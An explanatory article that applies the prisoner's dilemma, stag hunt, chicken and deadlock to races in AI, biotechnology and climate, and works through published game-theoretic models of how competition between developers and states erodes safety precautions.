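# Technology races and the prisoner's dilemma: AI, biotechnology and climate

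## The prisoner's dilemma and the argument that rivals must race

The prisoner's dilemma is a model from game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. Two players each choose between cooperating and acting selfishly. Acting selfishly is better for each player whatever the other does, but if both do it, they end up worse off than if both had cooperated. Economists and political scientists apply the model to arms races, pollution, overfishing and, more recently, the development of artificial intelligence (AI). The model formalizes a common argument against caution with a dangerous technology, which is that if one side slows down, its rivals will not.

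In September 2026 Mike Johnson, Speaker of the US House, ruled out a moratorium on AI development because "we will lose our edge to China" (Reuters, *Johnson says no moratorium on AI, would give China competitive edge*, 2026). In biotechnology, US health officials have announced measures to speed up drug research and regain the lead in clinical trials as China closes the gap (Semafor, *China rapidly catching up with US in biotech*). On climate, the argument is that a country that cuts its emissions pays for the cuts while other countries keep burning fossil fuels.

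### Where the game came from

Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised the prisoner's dilemma at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that had recruited mathematicians after the Second World War to study military strategy. EconPort's *The Prisoner's Dilemma*, a university teaching page, dates their experiment to January 1950. They had two colleagues play the game a hundred times in a row to test whether real people would reach the outcome that the new theory of games predicted. The colleagues did not settle into consistently selfish play. The mathematician John Nash, commenting on a draft, replied that this did not make selfishness irrational in a game played only once. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997, revised 2025) recounts this history. Flood continued to test the theory against behaviour, and his *Some Experimental Games* (1958) reported six experiments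 and analyses of people playing games and bargaining.

The mathematician Albert Tucker invented the story of the prisoners to explain the game to psychologists at Stanford. Rasmusen (2005) dates Tucker's handout to May 1950 and gives its title as "A Two-Person Dilemma". In the story, a prosecutor holds two suspects in separate cells and makes each the same offer. If only one confesses, that suspect goes free and the other serves a long sentence. If both confess, both go to prison but get early parole. If both stay silent, the prosecutor can convict them only on a minor charge, and both get token sentences. Each suspect does better by confessing, whatever the other does, so both confess and serve more time than if both had stayed silent. The name "prisoner's dilemma" first appeared in print in 1957, in a book by Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa.

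### Why both players race

Each player can restrain, which means developing the technology at the safer pace, or race, which means developing it faster but less safely. For climate, restraining means cutting emissions and racing means continuing to emit. A payoff is a number that ranks how much a player wants an outcome. In the table below, 4 is a player's best outcome and 1 is the worst, and the first number in each cell is your payoff.

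| | Rival restrains | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| You restrain | R, R (3, 3) | S, T (1, 4) |
| You race | T, S (4, 1) | P, P (2, 2) |

The letters are traditional. T is the temptation, the payoff for racing while the rival holds back. R is the reward that each player gets when both restrain, and P is the punishment that each gets when both race. S is the sucker's payoff, for restraining alone. The game is a prisoner's dilemma when, for each player,

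T > R > P > S.

If your rival restrains, you get R by restraining and T by racing, and T is higher. If your rival races, you get S by restraining and P by racing, and P is higher. Racing is therefore your dominant strategy, meaning an option that is better for a player whatever the others do. You can work this out without guessing what your rival will do or even knowing what your rival wants. Your rival can reason the same way, so you both race and both get P.

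A race by both players is also the game's only Nash equilibrium, the only set of choices from which no player gains by changing its own choice alone. A player who stops racing while the other continues drops from P to S. Restraint by both is not an equilibrium, because either player could move up from R to T by racing. An equilibrium is not necessarily a good outcome. Here both players prefer R to P, but neither can reach R alone. Flood and Dresher seem to have valued the game for this reason, because they took it as a counterexample to the idea that equilibria are the natural solutions of games.

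Racing is dominant because T > R and P > S, and the result is regrettable because R > P. If both players instead preferred mutual racing to mutual restraint, they would still race, but the game would be a deadlock and they would have nothing to regret. If either of the other two inequalities were reversed for both players, racing would no longer be dominant. With R > T, the game becomes a stag hunt, in which each player will hold back if sure enough that the other will too. With S > P, it becomes chicken, in which each player wants to race only if the other gives way.

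The two players need not be alike. Each inequality compares outcomes for the same player, so a rich country and a poor one can be in a prisoner's dilemma even if one stands to win or lose far more. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, much the same dilemma can arise when racing is the dominant strategy for only one of them. The other country may prefer mutual restraint to racing alone (it ranks R above T), but would rather both raced than restrain alone. If it knows that its rival will race regardless, it races too, and both get P.

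This is closer to what people usually mean by "if we slow down, they will not". Because the sentence is about the rival, a person can say it while sincerely preferring restraint by both sides to every other outcome, though the rival may doubt that preference. Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, called for a coordinated slowdown in September 2026. *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), an article in the Chinese state-run *Global Times*, cited Chinese experts who saw the American debate, including his call, as an effort to contain China's AI and keep the United States ahead. In the table's terms, the experts suspected Amodei of wanting T, although he presented himself as wanting R.

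### What the payoffs count

The payoffs in a prisoner's dilemma cover everything the players care about, including other people, promises and the survival of humanity. People often object that decent players would cooperate, but if a player cares enough about the others to prefer restraint, the payoffs in the table are wrong and the game is not a prisoner's dilemma.

If we treat the numbers in the table as sums of money, and each player values the other's money as much as its own, restraint by both is worth 3 + 3 = 6 to each player. If one player races alone, the outcome is worth 4 + 1 = 5 to each, and if both race, it is worth 2 + 2 = 4. Restraint is now better whether the rival restrains (6 against 5) or races (5 against 4), so it has become the dominant strategy. With these sums, restraint is dominant when each player values the other's money more than half as much as its own. Below that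 level, both still race even if they are somewhat generous.

Goodwill does not always push towards restraint either. Suppose two laboratories care only about the good of the world, and each believes that the world will be much safer if it builds the technology first. Each may then rank the outcomes T > R > P > S. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) describes a similar conflict between the recklessness of building AI too fast and the risk that not building it may leave it to authoritarian powers. Whether a race is a prisoner's dilemma therefore depends on how the participants rank the four outcomes, all things considered, and not on whether they are selfish. Those rankings are much harder to observe than money or missiles.

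### More than two actors

Most races have more than two actors. Suppose there are ten, and each one that races adds 3 to its own payoff but subtracts 1 from every actor's payoff, including its own. Each actor then gains 2 by racing, whatever the others do.

| Number of others racing | Your payoff if you restrain | Your payoff if you race |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 2 |
| 4 | −4 | −2 |
| 9 | −9 | −7 |

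In every row, an actor does better by 2 if it races. But if all ten race, each gains 3 and loses 1 for each of the ten racers, which leaves it at −7. If all ten held back, each would be at 0. An actor that races gains 2 for itself and takes a total of 9 from the other nine.

Whether this example is a prisoner's dilemma depends on the number of actors. If there are only two and both race, each gets 3 − 2 = 1, which is better than the 0 each gets if neither races, so the game is a deadlock. If three actors all race, the gain and the harm cancel out, and if four or more do, everybody loses. In general, an example of this kind is a prisoner's dilemma when the private gain from racing is larger than the racer's own share of the harm it causes, but smaller than the total harm each actor suffers if all race.

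A group can also benefit from restraint that is not universal. If four of the ten restrain themselves and six race, the four get −6 each, a little better than the −7 of a general race. The six get −3 each. They are free-riding, because they benefit from the others' restraint without restraining themselves, and any of the four could gain 2 by racing too.

Economists study the same structure in the public goods game, where each player can keep a sum of money or pay it into a pot that grows and is then divided among all players, including those who paid nothing. The "tragedy of the commons", described in a 1968 article by the ecologist Garrett Hardin, is similar. Each herdsman who adds a cow to an open pasture keeps the income from it, while all the herdsmen share the damage to the grass.

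Real hazards may not add up so evenly. If harm comes only once the number of racers passes some threshold, an actor who knows that its own restraint would keep the group below that threshold does better to hold back, so racing is no longer dominant. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy includes limiting fossil fuels among such cases, along with voting and keeping fertiliser out of a lake. But the actor has to know roughly what the others will do. In a large group whose members know little about each other, nobody can expect their own choice to decide whether the threshold is passed, and racing looks better again.

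### Technology races and the supply of safety

A technology race is a contest in which several actors develop the same technology, whoever finishes first gains more than the rest, and each can go faster by taking less care. The first-mover advantage is how much more the winner gains than the runner-up. A race also involves a shared hazard, a risk of disaster that one actor's speed imposes on everyone.

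*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND study by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), models a race between two countries. The prize is artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most or all of the economically or militarily valuable work that human minds do. Each country chooses either a baseline pace or an accelerated one that gives less priority to reducing risk. A country that accelerates alone is more likely to arrive first. But if either accelerates, both face the same expected harm from a catastrophe, even if the careful country wins. The model is a prisoner's dilemma only for some sizes of the prize and the expected harm.

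Developers in such a contest do too little about safety because each one bears the full burden of its precautions but gets only part of the benefit. A laboratory that spends six months testing a system before release loses that time, and perhaps the lead, while its competitors, their customers and everyone else share the benefit of a lower risk of disaster. In the example of the ten actors, an actor that holds back gives up 3 and spares itself a loss of 1. It also spares the other nine 1 each, but an actor that counts only its own gains and losses ignores that benefit. Racing developers still have good reason to fix faults that would drive away their own customers, but they do too little to prevent harms that fall mostly on other people.

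Knowing about the danger does not remove the incentive to race. The textbook chapter *Game Theory*, written for students of AI safety, uses the prisoner's dilemma to explain why AI races might continue even if every party agreed that they carried a high risk of catastrophe. It compares these races with pollution and climate change. In the example of the ten actors, each would still gain 2 by racing even if all of them knew every payoff in the table.

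### The race argument

The argument that rivals must race has five premises:

1. The actors and their two options are as described: each chooses, once and for itself, either to restrain or to race.
2. Racing is better for each actor whatever the others do.
3. All of them prefer restraint by all to a race by all.
4. No agreement among them can be made binding.
5. The payoffs are given and cannot be changed.

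Conclusion: all of them race, and all are worse off than if all had restrained.

The conclusion follows if the premises are true, so a critic has to find a false one. The first premise treats a country as a single chooser and assumes that speed and safety trade off. Abraham and colleagues list the link between speed and risk among the assumptions of their model that later work could relax. Complaints about falling behind in biotechnology often don't involve this link. In BioSpace's *China poses increasing security risk as US biotech innovation edge erodes*, Caitlin Frazer, who directs a US commission on biotechnology and national security, warns that her country is "at risk of being out-innovated" by China. She is worried about lost manufacturing capacity and lost ground in basic research. A country could rebuild both without lowering its safety standards, so this rivalry is not yet a race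 in the sense of the table. The first premise also assumes that the actors choose only once, but rivals who meet repeatedly can reward and punish each other.

The prediction that everyone races depends on the second premise, and the everyday claim supports only part of that premise. *Mike Johnson Punts on Jake Tapper's AI Regulation Question* (Murphy, 2026) reports Johnson's warning on CNN that "China will overlap us" if the US government begins to regulate AI. If he is right, China will race when America holds back. It does not follow that China would race if America raced, or that America would do better to race if China held back. The prediction does not need the third premise, but without it there is no dilemma and no reason for anyone to want a way out of the race.

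As for the fourth, a promise alone does little in a true prisoner's dilemma, because a player who fully trusts it still does better by racing (T is above R). An agreement has to include a penalty for breaking it. For the ten actors, a guaranteed penalty of more than 2 for racing would make restraint the dominant strategy. Johnson said he was sure that the American and Chinese presidents needed to "make commitments to one another", Reuters reported, and in the same remarks he rejected a transnational agency to regulate AI. Such commitments would need some other way to penalize cheating.

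A penalty works by changing the payoffs, so the fourth premise is strictly a special case of the fifth. The two are still worth separating because payoffs can also change without any agreement. An actor may come to believe that the hazard is larger than it thought, or that second place is nearly as good as first, and may then rank the four outcomes differently.

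## Other games a race can be, and the numbers that decide which

Changing the order of the four payoffs turns the prisoner's dilemma into a different game. Three of the alternatives come up often in the study of arms races. As before, T is your payoff if only you race, R if both players show restraint, P if both race, and S if only you show restraint.

| Game | Order of payoffs | Your best reply if the rival restrains | Your best reply if the rival races |
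|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | T > R > P > S | Race | Race |
| Stag hunt | R > T > P > S | Restrain | Race |
| Chicken | T > R > S > P | Race | Restrain |
| Deadlock | T > P > R > S | Race | Race |

### Stag hunt, chicken and deadlock

The stag hunt comes from a parable by the philosopher Jean-Jacques Rousseau. A group of hunters has surrounded a stag, and all of them will eat well if all stay at their posts. If one leaves to chase a rabbit, that hunter eats a little, the stag escapes and the others go hungry. Every hunter would prefer the stag, but one who doubts the others does better to chase the rabbit. Applied to a race between two sides, the game therefore has two Nash equilibria, one in which both hold back and one in which both race. The political scientist Jervis (1978) applied the parable to arms in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*. Each state likes general disarmament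 best, being the only armed state second, an arms race third and being the only unarmed state last. A state may still arm because it fears that the other side misunderstands the situation or cannot control itself. Voicing that fear gives the other side more reason to arm too.

A stag hunt differs from a prisoner's dilemma only in whether players rank R above T, and planners sometimes fail to compare the two. Jervis quotes a British army memo of 1903 in which W. G. Nicholson considered building a railway to Seistan, near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. If only Britain built one, it would gain a defensive advantage at considerable cost. If only Russia built one, it would gain an offensive advantage. If both did, the advantages would cancel out and Britain would have spent its money for nothing. Nicholson concluded that building was better on balance. He never mentioned the option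 of neither country building, although his own reasoning implied that this was better for Britain than two railways.

In chicken, two drivers speed towards each other down the middle of a road. A driver who swerves loses face, but a crash is worse for both. There are again two equilibria, and in each, one player races while the other gives way. A nuclear crisis is a game of chicken if each government wants the other to back down but would rather back down than fight. According to Jervis, a rivalry becomes chicken when a breakdown is so damaging that both sides rank it last. Each side then tries to convince the other that it will stand firm, perhaps by committing itself in advance or by pretending not to understand the danger.

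In *Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy*, Oye (1985) gives an example of deadlock in which the United States and the Soviet Union both prefer an arms race to arms control, so their negotiators have nothing to achieve. He repeats his colleague Harrison Wagner's warning that anyone who sees a conflict should suspect deadlock before asking why the rivals missed a common interest.

Seeing two rivals race is not enough to tell which game they are in. A race by both is an equilibrium of the prisoner's dilemma, the deadlock and the stag hunt, and it can happen in chicken if each player expects the other to give way. The subject of the rivalry does not determine the game either. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a set of scenarios for testing AI models, pairs capability races with the prisoner's dilemma, brinkmanship with chicken and the adoption of safe practices with the stag hunt. In one of its prisoner's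 dilemmas, a defence minister is negotiating limits on autonomous strike drones, and the minister's best outcome is to accelerate while the rival keeps to the limits. A minister who feared the drones more might rank a verified limit first, which would make the same negotiation a stag hunt.

### Why states that want only safety still arm

Players in a stag hunt don't want to exploit each other, so greed cannot explain why they race. Jervis explains it by the security dilemma, in which many of the steps a state takes to protect itself make other states less safe. Bars on the windows protect a household without threatening its neighbors, but the navy Britain needed before the First World War to keep its shipping lanes open could also seize German trade and colonies, whether or not Britain intended it to.

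The dilemma is worse when attack is easier than defence, because a state that waits may lose everything, and when defensive weapons look the same as offensive ones. If they look different, a state can protect itself without threatening its neighbours, and it can judge their intentions by what they buy. Land-based missiles can destroy the other side's missiles as well as retaliate, so neither side can ignore the other's building programme. Missiles on submarines are poor weapons against other submarines, so Jervis argued that if both sides relied on them, each could build as many as it liked and the other would not need to respond.

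States act on what they believe about these things. Before 1914, most European leaders expected attackers to win quickly and with few losses, which gave each side a reason to strike first. In fact, trenches and machine guns gave the defence an overwhelming advantage. Jervis thinks that if the leaders had understood this, each country could have made itself secure without threatening the others, and nobody would have gained by mobilizing first.

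This fear is mainly a fear of S, the payoff for restraining alone. In the American debate over whether to rush the hydrogen bomb, the two sides disagreed about how bad second place would be. Opponents of a crash programme thought their country had enough of a margin to survive a Soviet lead, while supporters thought that if the Soviets got the bomb first, "catastrophe becomes all but certain". A state that can survive second place can wait to see what its rival does, so it has less need to race out of fear.

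### A model of the race to AGI

We need estimates of the payoffs to tell which game a particular race is. In the one-shot model of Abraham and colleagues, the payoffs depend on four quantities. Two countries choose their pace simultaneously, and exactly one reaches AGI first. The winner gets A, and the runner-up gets B, the value of adopting AGI that someone else has built. If both countries choose the same pace, each has a 50% chance of winning. If only one races, the slower country wins with probability x, which is below one half. If either country races, both lose c, the expected harm from a catastrophe.

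Suppose that A = 10, B = 2 and x = 0.3. These numbers are only for illustration.

| Outcome for you | Payoff | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| You race alone (T) | (1 − x)A + xB − c | 7.6 − c |
| Both restrain (R) | 0.5A + 0.5B | 6 |
| Both race (P) | 0.5A + 0.5B − c | 6 − c |
| You restrain alone (S) | xA + (1 − x)B − c | 4.4 − c |

If the rival restrains, racing changes your payoff from R to T:

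T − R = (0.5 − x)(A − B) − c

Racing raises your chance of winning from 0.5 to 1 − x, an increase of 0.5 − x. Your expected gain from racing is that increase times the first-mover advantage, A − B. In the example, this is 0.2 × 8 = 1.6. Racing also exposes you and everyone else to the danger c.

If the rival races, racing changes your payoff from S to P:

P − S = (0.5 − x)(A − B)

The gain is the same 1.6, because racing now raises your chance of winning from 0.3 to 0.5. But c drops out, because the rival has already created the danger and you add nothing to it by joining in. In this model, racing is always the best reply to a rival that races.

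The game therefore depends on a country's best reply to a rival that shows restraint. If (0.5 − x)(A − B) is greater than c, racing is better in that case too, and the game is a prisoner's dilemma. If it is less than c, restraint is the best reply, and the game is what Abraham and colleagues call a coordination game, with payoffs ordered as in a stag hunt. In the example, c = 1 gives T = 6.6, R = 6, P = 5 and S = 3.4, which is a prisoner's dilemma. Raising c to 2 gives R = 6, T = 5.6, P = 4 and S = 2.4, which is a stag hunt.

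A fairly small change in a risk estimate can move a country from one game to the other. Suppose a catastrophe would cost each country 40, four times the value of winning. The boundary at c = 1.6 then corresponds to a 4% chance of catastrophe. Two governments could agree about everything, including the prize, except how much a race would add to that chance. If one thinks it would add 3%, racing is its dominant strategy, while if the other thinks it would add 5%, it would rather both countries held back.

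The boundary also depends on the other quantities. If the runner-up could quickly copy the winner, so that B rose from 2 to 6, the gain from racing would fall to 0.2 × 4 = 0.8, and c = 1 would be enough to make the game a stag hunt. If racing gave a bigger head start, so that the slower country's chance of winning fell to 10%, the gain would be 0.4 × 8 = 3.2, and the game would still be a prisoner's dilemma at c = 3. Abraham and colleagues also allow that coming second might be better than coming first. A − B would then be negative, and racing would be a mistake whatever the rival did.

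The two countries in this model are identical. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models unequal countries and finds cases in which the leader prefers to pause while the country behind races to catch up.

### How much trust restraint takes

Abraham and colleagues do not calculate how sure of your rival you must be before you restrain in a stag hunt, but the answer follows from their payoffs. Let q be the probability that the rival restrains. Racing gains you 1.6 in expected prize whatever the rival does. It costs you c only if the rival restrains, since otherwise the danger is there already, so its expected cost is qc. You should therefore restrain if

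qc > 1.6, or q > 1.6/c.

| c | Confidence in the rival needed for restraint |
|---|---|
| 1 | Impossible (160%) |
| 2 | 80% |
| 3.2 | 50% |
| 4 | 40% |
| 16 | 10% |

At c = 1, a government does better to race however much it trusts its rival, so the game is a prisoner's dilemma. At c = 2, restraint by both countries is an equilibrium and the outcome both like best, but it is fragile, because a government that thinks its rival 75% likely to hold back still does better to race. As the danger grows, restraint requires less trust. Above c = 3.2, a government that has no idea what its rival will do, and so puts the odds at even, should hold back.

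The rival is making the same calculation about you. Suppose your government and most people in the rival's government put c at 2, but you think there is a one in four chance that the rival's policy is controlled by sceptics who put it at 1 and would race whatever you did. The chance that the rival restrains is then at most 75%, below the 80% you need, so you race. If the rival can follow your reasoning, it will race as well, even if no sceptic is in charge. Two countries that both prefer mutual restraint can therefore end up racing without either having misjudged the danger. At c = 4, the same doubt would not start a race.

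### If the second racer adds to the danger

Abraham and colleagues assume that one racing country creates all the danger and that a second adds no more. They list this among the assumptions that later work might change, and there are reasons to doubt it. They count instability between great powers as part of c, and two countries seem more likely to fight if both are racing than if only one is. A country with a close rival also has less time to test what it has built.

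Suppose, as an illustrative addition to the model, that a race by both lowers each country's payoff by a further d, so that P = 6 − c − d. A country still gains 1.6 by racing, but it now has to compare that gain with the danger its own racing adds, which is c if the rival restrains itself and d if the rival races.

| | d below 1.6 | d above 1.6 |
|---|---|---|
| c below 1.6 | Prisoner's dilemma | Chicken |
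| c above 1.6 | Stag hunt | Restraint is dominant |

With c = 1 and d = 2, the payoffs are T = 6.6, R = 6, S = 3.4 and P = 3. Each country does best by racing alone, but if its rival is certain to race, it does better to hold back, so the game is chicken. The appendix to the RAND study treats chicken as generally unrealistic for AGI, because in the original model it could arise only under unusual conditions, such as the slower country being more likely to win. Chicken can arise without such conditions if a second racer adds enough danger.

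In this version, by contrast, the more confident you are that your rival will hold back, the more reason you have to race. Restraint is better for you if qc + (1 − q)d is greater than 1.6. With c = 1 and d = 2, that means q must be below 40%.

With c = 2 and d = 2, the payoffs are R = 6, T = 5.6, S = 2.4 and P = 2. Restraint is now dominant, so a country should hold back even without a treaty, inspections or any knowledge of its rival's plans. Even if the claim that "if we slow down, they will not" were true, it would not be a reason to race.

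### If racing pays early

Racing may also bring rewards before anyone reaches AGI, such as new medicines or higher output. The RAND study includes these interim returns in its repeated model but not in its one-shot version. Suppose each country that races gets an early benefit of 2, with c = 1 and d = 0. The payoffs become T = 8.6, P = 7, R = 6 and S = 3.4, which makes the game a deadlock. Each country still bears the danger but gives more weight to the early benefit.

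Abraham and colleagues consider a game in which a race by both is the best outcome, but call it implausible because c would have to be negative, meaning that catastrophe would be good for everyone. An early benefit can give a similar result even when catastrophe is harmful, if the benefit exceeds c + d, the total danger of a mutual race. A much smaller benefit can also change the game. With c = 2, where the game was a stag hunt, an early benefit of 0.5 raises T to 6.1, just above R, and makes the game a prisoner's dilemma again.

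People who disagree about whether to slow down may therefore disagree about the early benefits as much as about the danger. Someone who expects AI to cure major diseases within a few years may accept the risk estimates of those who want to slow down and still not see the race as a prisoner's dilemma.

### What each game calls for

In a prisoner's dilemma, restraint needs enforcement. With c = 1 and no extra cost or benefit, a penalty for racing would make restraint dominant if it were more than 1.6 and sure to be imposed. A smaller penalty can still help. A penalty of 1 lowers T to 5.6 and P to 4, which turns the game into a stag hunt in which a country should hold back if it is more than 60% sure that its rival will too. Countries can also reduce their own temptation to race. Oye compares countries that do this to firms that spend money on special training and machinery, money they would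 lose if a deal with a partner broke down. But such a commitment can leave whoever makes it more exposed if the other side cheats.

A stag hunt calls for assurance, and inspection is one way to provide it. If inspectors could give enough warning for the slower country to raise its chance of winning from 30% to 45%, the gain from racing alone would fall from 1.6 to 0.4. At c = 2, the confidence needed would drop from 80% to 20%. At c = 1, the same warning would turn the prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt in which the confidence needed is 40%. Enforcement and assurance therefore overlap, because good inspection also reduces what a cheat can win. Jervis adds that inspectors cannot rule out a later change of intentions but can warn of one.

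Even rivals who trust each other must agree on what to do together. The forum post *Most Prisoner's Dilemmas are Stag Hunts; Most Stag Hunts are Schelling Problems* gives the example of two friends who want to meet at a pub but prefer different pubs. Either pub is better than spending the evening apart, but each friend may hold out for their favourite. Countries negotiating limits on AI could have the same problem. At c = 2, one treaty might give your country 6.3 and the rival 5.7, while another might give the reverse. Each country does better under either treaty than in a race (4) or by racing alone (5.6). The two could still fail to agree on which treaty to sign, and race as a result.

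In Chicken, the two sides need a way to settle who yields. Reassurance can backfire, because a rival that is sure you will hold back has more reason to race. Threats are risky too, since both sides may make them and neither may back down. Oye notes that repeated play can make this worse, because a driver may refuse to swerve now to earn a reputation for never swerving. The two sides would avoid the contest if they accepted a rule in advance, for instance that the country further behind yields in return for a share of the leader's gains.

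In a deadlock, neither side wants an agreement, so inspectors and penalties have nothing to enforce. Restraint becomes possible only if at least one side changes what it wants or believes, and rivals sometimes try to bring this about. Oye reports that during the first strategic arms talks between the United States and the Soviet Union, American negotiators tried to teach their Soviet counterparts the logic of mutual assured destruction, under which neither side gains from being able to defend itself against the other's missiles. In the AGI example with an early benefit of 2, the comparable step would be to convince both governments that c is above 2. They would then prefer mutual restraint to a race, but at any c below 3.6 racing would still be dominant, so they would be in a prisoner's dilemma and would need enforcement.

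## How competition lowers spending on safety: models and an experiment

The countries in the RAND model choose between two speeds, but in practice a developer can give up a little safety at a time, by testing for a month less or skipping one precaution, and so can its competitors. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; published in *AI & Society* in 2016) models a race of this kind to build the first powerful AI.

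### How safe the winner can afford to be

Each team in the model has a fixed capability, which reflects its talent and resources. It chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds the AI first. The winner's safety level is also the probability that the AI works as intended, whatever precautions the other teams took. If the winner chose 0.4, there is a 60% chance of a disaster, which leaves every team with nothing.

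A team gets 1 if its own AI succeeds and 0 if there is a disaster. If a rival's AI succeeds, the team gets 1 minus its enmity, a number from 0 to 1 that measures how much it minds losing. A team with an enmity of 0 does not care who wins, while one with an enmity of 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose the teams know each other's capabilities, the leader is 0.2 more capable than the runner-up, and enmity is 0.5. If the leader took full precautions, the runner-up could overtake it with a safety level just below 0.8. Overtaking would be worth almost 0.8 to the runner-up, while letting the leader win would be worth 0.5, so the runner-up would overtake.

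The leader has to lower its own safety until overtaking no longer pays. At 0.6, the runner-up could still win with just under 0.4, and would get only 0.3 (half of 0.6) by losing. At 0.4, the runner-up would have to go down to 0.2 to win, and it can get 0.2 by losing, so it has no reason to try. The leader wins with a safety level of 0.4, and the chance of disaster is 60%. In general,

winner's safety = lead in capability ÷ enmity,

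up to a maximum of 1. If enmity doubled to 1, the winner's safety would fall to 0.2. If the lead were 0.5 or more, the leader could afford complete safety.

This competition leaves both teams worse off. If both had taken full precautions, the leader would still have won, and the payoffs would have been 1 and 0.5 instead of 0.4 and 0.2. The leader would willingly take full precautions if the runner-up did too, and cuts corners only because the runner-up would otherwise overtake it. Similarly, a country that prefers mutual restraint may race because its rival is certain to.

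### More teams, more enmity, more information

To find the average risk, Armstrong and colleagues draw each team's capability at random between zero and some maximum. When the maximum is high, differences in capability matter more than differences in precautions, so a team gains less by skimping on precautions. The table applies their formulas to a maximum of 1, where the best possible team leads the worst by as much as a team would gain by dropping all its precautions.

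| Teams | Enmity | Disaster risk if no capabilities are known | If each team knows only its own | If all are public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

Greater enmity never lowers the risk in this model. Adding teams has a less consistent effect. When capabilities are public, the average lead shrinks from one third with two teams to one sixth with five, which leaves the winner less room for precautions.

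When each team knows only its own capability, extra teams can make the race safer. If the maximum capability is 5 and enmity is 0.5, the risk falls from 3% with two teams to 1.3% with five. Only weak teams take risks in this case, and a weak team is less likely to beat four rivals than one. If capabilities are public, with the same maximum and enmity, going from two teams to five raises the risk from 10% to 22%.

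Armstrong and colleagues were most surprised to find that the risk is lowest when no team knows even its own capability, because a team then cannot tell that it is weak or that a rival is close behind. If each team already knows its own capability, making capabilities public can lower or raise the risk. It lowers the risk from 56% to 42% in the first row of the table, but raises it from 3% to 10% with a maximum of 5.

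The teams in this model learn how close a rival is, but they have no agreement to keep. Inspection helps players in a stag hunt by showing whether a rival is keeping to an agreed pace, so the model's result does not directly count against it. A real inspection could reveal both whether a rival is keeping to the agreement and how close it is, and so could reassure a government about its rival's intentions while alarming it about the rival's progress.

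Enmity is easier to change than capability, and Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, study one way to lower it, a pledge by all the developers to give away part of any enormous profits. In the example with a lead of 0.2, suppose each team pledges half and values money given to the chosen causes 80% as much as money it keeps. Under their formula, the effective enmity then falls from 0.5 to 0.28, because the teams are competing for a smaller prize, and the winner's safety rises from 0.4 to 0.72. Expected payoffs rise from 0.4 to 0.65 for the winner, even though it gives away half its prize, and from 0.2 to 0.47 for the loser. But each team has to trust the others to pay, and Bova and colleagues accept that a company with such an AI might be powerful enough to obstruct the courts.

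### When speed is worth having for itself

In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, the only benefit of going faster is a better chance of coming first. In *To regulate or not*, by Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019), a faster developer also earns income sooner. Two developers have to complete a number of steps, each of which brings some income from early products. The first to finish takes a large prize, which the two split if they tie. A SAFE developer pays a cost at each step and moves at speed 1, while an UNSAFE developer pays nothing and moves faster, say at 1.5. A developer that is always unsafe risks a setback that wipes out everything it has earned, and one that is unsafe half the time runs half that risk.

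These developers belong to a population in which each tends to copy those who do better, rather than working out its own best reply. Some are always safe, some are always unsafe, and some start safe and then copy their rival's last move. Han and colleagues ask which behaviour spreads, and whether it gives the developers the highest average payoff.

In a short race, the prize is worth much more than the income earned along the way. Two unsafe developers split the prize just as two safe ones do, but they reach it 1.5 times as fast. If their risk of a setback is p, they earn 1.5 × (1 − p) times as much per unit of time as the safe pair, so they do better when p is below 33%.

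Unsafe behaviour can spread at much higher risks than that. When a safe developer meets an unsafe one, the unsafe one takes the whole prize. In a population with equal numbers of both, safe developers do better only if the risk is above 78%. Between 33% and 78%, the developers would all earn more if all were safe, but imitation leads them to be unsafe.

The next table sorts these cases into the games from the previous section. It omits the small income from each step and sets the payoff of a developer in a safe pair at 1.

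| Setback risk | T | R | P | S | Game | Behaviour that spreads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2.4 | 1 | 1.2 | 0 | Deadlock | Unsafe |
| 50% | 1.5 | 1 | 0.75 | 0 | Prisoner's dilemma | Unsafe |
| 70% | 0.9 | 1 | 0.45 | 0 | Stag hunt | Unsafe |
| 90% | 0.3 | 1 | 0.15 | 0 | Stag hunt | Safe |

The game is a prisoner's dilemma only between 33% and 67%, where individual and collective interest conflict in the strict sense. At 70%, a developer sure of meeting a safe rival would want to be safe too, but the population still becomes unsafe because being safe against an unsafe rival earns nothing.

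With five developers instead of two, unsafe behaviour spreads at risks of up to 94%. A larger group is more likely to include at least one unsafe developer, and that developer wins. The lower boundary stays at 33%.

### When a safety rule does harm

At a risk of 20%, a rule that made every developer choose safety would lower their average payoff from 1.2 to 1. At 90%, the rule would change little, since developers already choose safety. Han and colleagues conclude that regulating a short race helps only when the risk lies between the two boundaries. *Mediating Artificial Intelligence Developments through Negative and Positive Incentives* (2020) starts from the same division and considers rewards as well as sanctions.

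In a very long race, the income from each step matters more than the distant prize, and developers can end up too cautious. With Han and colleagues' numbers, and no regulator to catch unsafe developers, everybody earns more by being unsafe as long as the risk is below 50%. But developers who copy their rivals can make safety the norm at any risk above 25%. When that happens at a risk between 25% and 50%, stricter monitoring would leave developers worse off, and Han and colleagues suggest encouraging risk-taking instead.

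This result for long races depends partly on a payoff table in which a developer that copies an unsafe rival runs no risk of a setback. When a setback hits both developers equally, the 25% threshold rises to 50% and the gap closes.

In an article for general readers, Han, Pereira and Lenaerts (2022) advised regulators to find out how long each AI race is likely to last. They warned that one rule for all races would give poor results, and said that the races expected to end soonest would be the most important to regulate.

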